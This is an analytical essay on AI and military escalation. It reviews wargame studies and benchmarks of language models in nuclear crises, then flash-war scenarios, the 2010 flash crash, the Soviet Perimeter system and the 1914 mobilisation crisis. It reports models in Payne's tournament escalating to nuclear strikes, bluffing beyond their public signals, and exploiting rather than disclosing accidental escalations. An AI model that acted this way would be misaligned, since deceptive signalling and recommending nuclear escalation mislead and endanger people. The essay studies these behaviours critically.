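Software has influenced how governments judge the seriousness of threats before. During the Cold War, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

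An LLM's bias would be harder to trace, because the model learns from an enormous body of text, including decades of Cold War writing on how to fight and threaten. Researchers have tested how such models behave by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models and eight invented nations. According to the summary of their results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

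Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. No other study discussed here compared models with people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models in this study were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models could be more aggressive, and that their answers changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been more reluctant than models to use nuclear weapons.

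Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Payne's own tournament, published in February 2026, used the newer GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

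In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

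Deadlines greatly changed the results. Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |
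| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted with restraint when it had no deadline, and opponents learned to take advantage of this. It became far more aggressive under a deadline, which surprised opponents who still expected restraint. On the last turn of a resource dispute it was losing, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

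Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which tends to reward harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. A simpler explanation for some of the change is that the game stops at the deadline, so a nuclear strike on the last turn cannot draw retaliation, whereas a real government would still face the consequences. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

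### Why no model backed down

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option that models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have left models able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

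The scoring gave the models good reason to escalate. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models were not given these formulas, but they did receive the results of every earlier turn. In such a game, a concession loses ground immediately and helps only if the opponent eases off too.

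The briefings also encouraged aggression. One said that three allies were watching and would reconsider their commitments if the model backed down. Another said that the side striking first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Any player who believed this was already past the tipping point in the waiting game, where fear of attack makes striking the better choice. In that scenario, Gemini deliberately ordered an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. Claude, given the same warning in another game, noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

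Payne cites such differences to answer the charge that he scripted the outcome. He argues that if the briefings determined behaviour, the three models should have behaved alike, and each should have changed its behaviour when it switched sides. In the scenario with the watching allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a game that lasted 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The choice of model clearly mattered, but a briefing can make every model more aggressive without making them all behave alike, and all seven scenarios put pressure on the players to stand firm.

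Some of what looks like a model's temperament may also come from following the character description it was given. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable and as deciding "with bravado", and Gemini's private notes repeated these phrases to explain its erratic play as a deliberate strategy.

These features also affect the most quoted result, that nuclear weapons were used short of all-out war in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike as nuclear use, but two of the rungs above that level are threats against the enemy's homeland. Some games may therefore have been counted when a side had only threatened to use nuclear weapons.

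The tournament also provides evidence on whether threats make the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, from announcements to strikes, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25 per cent of the time. Of 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 27 per cent led to de-escalation. In the other 73 per cent, the opponent either escalated or carried on as before, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Threats seldom produced retreat in this game, but these results don't show that they provoked escalation.

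### Accidents on the escalation ladder

Payne added a rule to imitate technical failures, unauthorised acts and misunderstood orders. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an announcement, the game might replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The game reported the accident to the model whose action it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the new action.

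Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. Small risks add up quickly when players keep taking them. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, twenty such actions will produce at least one accident about 88 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets, and the rule moved the strikes up three rungs. Gemini's attack was the only all-out war that a model chose.

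The effect of an accident depended on how far the crisis had already escalated. A jump of three rungs could take a state from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to threatening to strike the opponent's forces, or from a campaign of tactical strikes to destroying cities. This is a small-scale example of a fragile equilibrium, in which aggressive choices reduce the size of the disturbance needed to cause a catastrophe. Payne built this relationship into the rules, so the games illustrate it but don't show that real accidents work the same way. A real crisis might even become safer in one respect as it worsened, if leaders took personal control and checked every order.

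The models were free to choose how to respond to accidents. Their instructions suggested they consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Several looked for an advantage instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to exploit the same impression to keep territory. Opponents treated accidents as evidence of aggressive intentions. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

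Assuming the worst was not necessarily an error in this tournament. Going by Payne's figures, models went well beyond their announced intentions in roughly 100 of about 650 actions. Even if all 46 accidents were among those, more than half of the surprises were deliberate, so an opponent who assumed the worst would have been right more often than not. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. Such frequent bluffing makes accidents more dangerous, because an honest explanation of one might persuade nobody.

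### The same question five times

Payne's games are detailed but few. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, instead tested models on many short scenarios. International-relations experts wrote 151 of them, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions, then put each one to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

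The escalation questions had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. The share of answers in which a model chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

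The models also did not consistently avoid backing down. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate 58 per cent of the time. Payne's tournament used a different version of Gemini, but the contrast suggests that the models there made no concessions largely because of the game.

All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent. Some of the variation comes from a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. An operator could make the advice more consistent by turning this setting down, but that would not make it wiser. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

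An official who consults an AI model that gives inconsistent advice can repeat a question until he gets the answer he wants. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking five times gives him a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then present it as the model's advice.

The country being advised affected the models' choices more than added pressure did. When the models were advising North Korea, they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country differences may be sensible, since some states, such as Pakistan, have policies of threatening early nuclear use, and a quarter of the hand-reviewed answers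 for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But if analysts used the same models to predict a rival's actions, similar assumptions could lead them to expect the worst from some countries before anything had happened, although the benchmark did not test this.

Multiple-choice questions make answers easy to count but leave out much of diplomacy. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. On arms control, where the listed options were to cooperate or refuse, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time, so having only two options had made those models look more obstructive than they were.

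It is also unclear whether 8 or 23 per cent is high. The experts wrote scenarios in which nuclear weapons could plausibly matter, and nobody put the same questions to human officials. The benchmark can therefore show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE does, but not whether either model is more aggressive than the people it would advise.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game with almost none of the recognisable features of a crisis. Two AI agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as one attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. This game is harsher than the waiting game, in which both sides like peace best, because an agent has a reason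 to attack even if it is certain that the other will not.

Four models played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 games in all.

| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents, able to send public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before either agent had provoked the other.

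Some of the increase in wars with three agents arises because there is one more player who could attack. GPT-5 Mini fought in 75 per cent of its two-agent games, the rate expected if each agent attacked half the time. Three such agents would fight in 87.5 per cent of games, but the actual figure was 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet's behaviour changed more clearly, from no attacks in the basic version to war in 30 per cent of its three-agent games.

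The 100 per cent figure reflects a textbook argument called backward induction. In the last round, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it should attack. Expecting an attack in the last round, it should also attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. Several models cited the argument by name. It was almost certainly in their training data, so the result may show how well they know game theory and little about how they would handle a real dispute. The result resembles Payne's finding that deadlines made GPT-5.2 dangerous, though in both cases the model had no reason to consider anything after the game ended.

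Messages reduced war even though they were not binding. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Others promised restraint and asked for the same in return. This supports Fearon's view that communication can resolve mutual fear, at least in part. But communication helps only if both sides have some reason to use it honestly. Payne's models could also make public statements, and they used them to threaten and to hide accidents.

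### From a recommendation to a decision

No model behaves the same way in all these studies. Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful player in Chupilkin's games and a calculating aggressor in Payne's. GPT-5 was Chupilkin's most warlike model, while GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that it lost every one against another model. The studies used different versions and different rules, so a ministry that tested a model in one setting would know little about its behaviour in another. Developers have already replaced all three of Payne's models, and his percentages may not apply to their successors. A ministry faces the same uncertainty each time it updates its adviser.

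The strongest evidence is for the narrow finding that models readily recommend nuclear threats but mostly avoid nuclear war. In the benchmark, threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. In Payne's games, Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them. Such advice could make peace more fragile even if no model ever recommended starting a war, though an official might find it reassuringly moderate. The British experiments suggest that nuclear threats encourage the other side to rearm, and Payne's accident rule shows how a limited move could become unlimited if something went wrong at a high level of escalation.

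The effect of an AI adviser's aggressive advice depends on the people who receive it. In the simulations, a model's choice takes effect immediately. In a real crisis, officials would first have to accept the recommendation, and they may distrust it, consult allies or know something that the model does not. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials might still defer to the machine because of automation bias, or they might dismiss a proposal to threaten a city as absurd. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the decisions people make. The most useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions.

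## Automatic responses faster than human decision

An official still has to accept an AI adviser's recommendation to strike, but a response that a government has fixed in advance follows the event without an official's decision. The flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine requires two such governments, whose automated responses trigger each other.

### Two reasonable rules

The exchange would run as a loop. System A detects an action by the other side and responds under a preset rule. System B's sensors detect the response but not the reason for it, so System B classifies it as hostile under its own rule and responds. System A detects that response, and the loop repeats. Commanders on both sides see a growing list of enemy actions, and each side needs minutes to work out that its own system provoked some of them.

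Suppose two hostile states each keep 20 armed drones in the air near their border, with more on launch pads behind it. State A has the longer stretch to guard, so its software launches three extra drones for every two extra that State B is flying. B's software matches A's extra drones one for one to avoid falling behind. Each side takes ten seconds to respond, and A rounds up to a whole drone.

One day B sends up two extra drones to look for one that has crashed. A responds with three. B matches them, and A goes up to five. B's extra drones increase every 20 seconds, from 2 to 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27, 41 and 62. A's software is also set to open fire when B has more than 80 drones in the air, because A's planners think that many could overwhelm the border posts. B's total passes 80 after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A's drones fire, and B's software sends missiles at the pads those drones were launched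 from. The crews at the pads are the first people killed.

Each launch rule would pass a test against an opponent who does not react. If B had kept only its two search drones in the air, A would have flown three and stopped. But together, the rules multiply any disturbance by about 1.5 on every round, above the limit of 1 in Richardson's model. Neither side could have found this by testing its own software, because the other side's rule is secret. If B had launched only one extra drone for every two of A's, the build-up would not have grown.

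Speed alone does not make the pair unstable, as in the delay calculation for Richardson's equations. Officers who followed the same rules by telephone and took ten hours over each response would also end up with B flying 82 drones. But that would take nearly a week, and by then somebody would probably have asked about the search party. A limit of 40 drones in A's software would also have prevented the shooting, so a flash war requires programmers to leave such limits out or set them too high.

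Real systems may follow rules that nobody can write down simply. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, worries that a weapon could adopt a strategy of pre-emptive attack that its commanders never foresaw. Recorded data might later show why it fired the first shot, but the fighting would already have started. A more adaptable enemy could easily beat a fully predictable weapon, so armed forces have a reason to accept some unpredictability. They also can't learn much from watching two systems interact if either side is about to replace its system.

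Leys cites AlphaGo as evidence that automated systems can use unexpected strategies. The program beat the best human Go player in 2017 and played moves that experts found alien. But it never broke the rules of Go. A weapon firmly banned from shooting first would be similarly constrained, as long as it could tell who had shot first.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In a well-documented case, automated systems drove one another into a stock market collapse on May 6, 2010. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their inquiry that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

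Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. According to the summary of the inquiry in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk by 55 per cent since the early morning. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

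High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches. They avoid holding large stocks of anything, so they soon began to sell, increasingly to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2.45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The mutual fund's program was set to sell about 90 more contracts for every extra 1,000 traded, so this trading made it sell more, although few people other than the high-frequency traders were buying. The E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

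At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but could not complete a trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed and were almost back to their earlier level by 3.08. The halt may have ended the collapse, even though the mutual fund's program, whose order had started it, went on selling until about 2.51, while prices were rising.

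Uncoordinated pauses did harm elsewhere. Many firms' programs had stopped trading so that staff could check whether the falling prices were real. So many firms withdrew at once that some shares had hardly any buyers left. Many trades went through at absurd prices, some at a cent a share or less and others as high as $100,000.

### The dispute over the cause

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records that identify the account behind each trade. It concludes that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could reach them. The official account of the trigger relied partly on an early version of the paper, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

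Prosecutors later blamed the 2010 flash crash on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price, with no intention of completing them. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted spoofing and wire fraud. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

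Sarao pleaded guilty, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They find the official explanation consistent with the data, and also allow that the market may have been near a critical point, where any of millions of actions could have started the fall. If it was, identifying the trigger would explain little about why the market fell.

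They are less sure than the official inquiry that the five-second halt caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of some trades arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began marking those trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The halt might have been necessary for this, or the timing might have been a coincidence.

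Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer "suggestive evidence" for another cause. Traders normally keep prices equal across marketplaces by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Just before the crash this trading broke down, so sellers in each marketplace could sell only to buyers there. Most of the mutual fund's sales came after the breakdown. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen calls the fund a victim of the crash, estimates that the sale cost it at least $98.6 million more than it should have, and says nobody yet understands the true cause.

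These researchers had years to study time-stamped records of the orders and trades. Two governments would have minutes or hours to agree on who started an exchange of fire, and their records would be secret and incomplete.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from their earlier level, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it lands. The Chicago exchange could also halt all trading in the E-Mini because it took place on the exchange's computers. No one has similar control over the weapons of two enemies. Each side can pause only its own, and a side that pauses alone may fear that the other will attack during the pause.

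Markets also tend to recover because a share that has become absurdly cheap attracts buyers. No similar incentive draws anyone into a battle to restore peace, although the losses from fighting give leaders a reason to stop once they know what is happening. The comparison overstates the danger of war in one respect. Trading programs that shut down when their data looked strange helped to wreck the market in individual shares, but weapons that shut down for the same reason would end the exchange of fire.

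The largest difference is travel time. An order to sell takes effect almost at once, but most weapons have to travel to their targets first. The table assumes that a person takes two minutes to decide on a response and a machine takes one second. The speeds and distances are round figures for illustration.

| Response | Time to take effect | Total with a human decision | Total with an automatic decision | Gain in speed |
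|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber command, using access gained earlier | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.1 seconds | More than 100-fold |
| Drone attacking from 500 metres at 100 km/h | 18 seconds | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 19 seconds | About 7-fold |
| Cruise missile flying 600 km at 900 km/h | 40 minutes | 42 minutes | 40 minutes | About 5 per cent |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 30 minutes | About 7 per cent |

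Machine speed makes a great difference to cyber operations and drones at close range, but very little to long-range missiles. Even in cyber operations, the advantage is smaller than it appears, because breaking into a network can take months and a system that retaliates has to work out whom to target.

Missile defence also leaves little time to decide, in this case because the incoming weapon arrives so quickly. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Leys quotes, spoke of missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. At about two kilometres a second, such a missile covers the last 30 kilometres to a ship in 15 seconds. The ship could be lost if its defences had to wait for a sailor's approval.

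A gun that shoots down a missile does not harm the enemy's forces or territory, so it gives the enemy's system little to respond to. This may be why many navies have used automatic guns for years without a flash war. The danger comes when the system misidentifies its target. During the Iraq War, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly forces. Leys notes that the operators had been trained to trust the software when threats moved too fast for people. In a crisis, a similar mistake against a rival's aircraft could start a loop of automatic responses.

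The machine-speed part of a flash war would therefore probably be short and local. Drones could turn a misunderstanding into a deadly border clash within minutes, but governments would have to use missiles, aircraft and troops to spread the war, and these move more slowly. By then leaders would face an ordinary crisis, with soldiers dead and no clear account of who was to blame. Automation would matter again if the rules for using the larger weapons were also fixed in advance.

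### Wargames with automated forces

No two armies have fought a flash war, so researchers have used wargames to study how one might happen. RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a game about a crisis. Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

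The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Giving machines more freedom signals commitment, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but it also removes people's ability to stop the escalation just when the crisis is at its worst.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Reactions would then be instant but restraint would come late, which is the dangerous combination in Richardson's model. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an attacker who kills a crew must expect a much stronger response than one who destroys a drone.

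The study acknowledges that its evidence is exploratory. Machines in a wargame behave as the designers think future machines will, so if the designers expect speed to cause trouble, it may do so in the game. One game also can't show how the same players would have fared with slower forces.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment, a set of crisis games run in early 2023 as a randomised trial that varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept trying to combine several instruments of power. This is compatible with RAND's result, because the CSIS players were choosing a strategy against a rival with more or less AI, while the escalation in RAND's game came from systems that acted faster than their commanders. Leaders may underrate the danger if a rival's automation makes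 no difference to their plans until the two sides' automated systems interact.

A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology typically enables deterrence failure but is not its main cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict. This implies that a flash war is possible between states already in a dispute but much less likely between states with no quarrel.

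### The Soviet precedent

The best-known system for automatic retaliation is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand". Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993. The journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union tested the whole system in November 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards.

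Leaders would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If it then passed launch authority to the small crew in its bunker, the crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version without people and rejected it, but some former Soviet officials have described a system that needed no human decision. If there was a crew, it is unclear whether they were really free to refuse. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter was still in service. Outsiders cannot confirm this or know whether Russia has since changed the rules.

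Perimeter is a weak precedent for a flash war because it passes on launch authority only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. By then the war has already started. A false warning of attack, like the one Petrov received, would not meet these conditions.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. Without it, a leader who believed missiles were on their way had to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of his whole arsenal. With the system switched on, he could wait to see whether the warning was true, since retaliation would follow even if he died. This argument depends on the leader trusting the system, whether or not the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which removed most of its value as a deterrent.

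### Why states automate anyway

Governments can understand all these dangers and still automate. Leys describes autonomy as both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, and thinks the advantage of moving first tempts states to build autonomous weapons before they have considered the strategic consequences. States also want weapons that can work without communications, because an enemy will try to jam radio links, destroy satellites and cut cables, and a drone that needs constant instructions is useless without them. Armed forces therefore want autonomy most when headquarters may be unable to call a weapon back.

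In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon treats speed as decisive and argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems, which do not always do what people intend. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

China's armed forces are also trying to decide faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The requests included systems to choose targets, to predict political unrest from news and social media, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

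The Chinese military also hopes that decision support systems will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its officer corps. But an officer would find it hard to overrule software that his superiors bought because they doubted his judgement. Because of automation bias, a system meant only to give advice could effectively make the decisions.

The requests show what the Chinese military wants, which may be more than it has. Most are for small projects due in three to six months, which suggests they are experiments, and none is for a major weapons system. The study covers no classified documents. Most of the systems it describes would collect information or advise commanders, so the study is strong evidence that the military wants to make decisions faster, but only weak evidence that it is moving towards automatic retaliation.

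Probasco and colleagues warn that these systems could cause miscalculation and escalation, and they want the United States to talk with China about using them responsibly. They also recommend that the United States reform its military purchasing, partly because China develops prototypes quickly. Both recommendations are sensible for a country that cannot rely on its rival to slow down. But if Chinese officials see American strategy the same way, each country has a reason to automate faster because it is wary of the other.

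### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Defenders of military AI reply that faster analysis is different from faster response. Suppose a government must act within 30 minutes of the first warning. If analysts need 20 minutes to assess the warning, leaders have 10 minutes to decide. Software that does the same work in 5 minutes gives them 25, which they could use to telephone the rival or wait for data from a second sensor.

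The leaders gain this time only if the analysis is good and the rival does not use similar software to shorten the warning. If faster targeting and launch preparations cut the warning from 30 minutes to 12, the leaders have seven minutes left, three fewer than before either side bought the software. They could also give up the extra time themselves, because a commander who has an answer after five minutes may feel pressure to act on it at once, particularly in an organisation that bought the software to act faster than its enemy.

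The argument is stronger for governments whose forces can survive an attack, because the 30-minute limit largely doesn't apply to them. They can use the software to check a warning thoroughly and still retaliate later if it proves true. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has to act before they are hit, so a faster warning may simply lead it to launch sooner.

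## How connections between states spread a local crisis

Wars that begin between two states often spread to others. The quarrel that led to the First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but within six weeks German troops were fighting in Belgium, which had no part in the quarrel. Jackson and Nei (2014) report in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* that about 40 per cent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 with more than 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries.

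A crisis can reach outsiders through several kinds of connection, and each can also help to contain it.

| Connection | What passes along it | How it can spread a crisis | How it can contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances and mobilisation plans | Promises to fight and orders to prepare | Allies join in, or prepare before they have decided to join | Attackers face a stronger defence, and allies can refuse support |
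| Trade | Goods and money | Shortages hurt countries outside the quarrel | Governments lose income by fighting |
| Shared digital networks | Data, software faults and malicious code | An attack or fault in one country disables systems elsewhere | Governments can compare data and warn each other |
| Public information | Reports, threats and rumours | Crowds demand a response before officials know the facts | Open evidence can expose a false claim |

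### From Sarajevo to Belgium

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb student, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austrian leaders blamed Serbia and wanted to punish it, but Russia might come to Serbia's aid, so they asked Germany for support before they acted. Under most of the commitments that spread the crisis, one government would act if another did.

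| Date in 1914 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even at the risk of war with Russia |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 24–25 July | Russia decides to stand by Serbia and begins secret military preparations |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29–30 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, then general mobilisation |
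| 1–3 August | Germany declares war on Russia and then on Russia's ally, France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain, which had promised to protect Belgian neutrality, declares war |

To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the border by rail, on schedules that staff officers had drawn up long before. Germany's schedule was designed for the Schlieffen Plan. Because Russia needed longer to mobilise, the German army would leave its eastern border lightly defended, send most of its troops west through Belgium, and try to defeat France before the Russians were ready. The plan became less likely to work with each day that Russia prepared and Germany waited.

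The German war plan was a human form of automation, because officers had decided in advance to attack France if Russia mobilised, whatever the quarrel was about. They also hurried more than the facts justified. Van Evera (1984) notes that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger.

Alliances did not always draw states into war automatically. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed out in August 1914, arguing that the treaty covered only defensive wars. Before a government could have software carry out such a promise, someone would have to define a defensive war.

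### War by timetable

A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War "war by timetable", meaning that leaders wanted to step back at the last moment but their armies' schedules left them no time. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), an exchange between scholars of the war's origins. He argues that leaders understood what military preparations could lead to and chose them anyway.

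Trachtenberg's main example is Russia's early measures. Russian leaders tried to keep these measures secret, which would have been unnecessary if they had thought them harmless. They knew that Germany might respond and that the crisis could then escalate very quickly. The general who ran the army's mobilisation section later wrote that the war was already decided on 24 July, though Trachtenberg considers this too extreme.

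The preparations also prompted the diplomacy that they later cut short. German leaders had refused to compromise because they thought Russia was bluffing. On 29 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. He might never have sent that message without the threat of war, which was brinkmanship in Schelling's sense.

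Trachtenberg largely agrees with Taylor that Russia's general mobilisation stopped talks that would normally have produced an agreement, but he rejects the view that the military took politicians by surprise. Timing still mattered a great deal. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered to back any reasonable German proposal and to stand aside if France and Russia refused it, but by then Berlin was learning of the general mobilisation.

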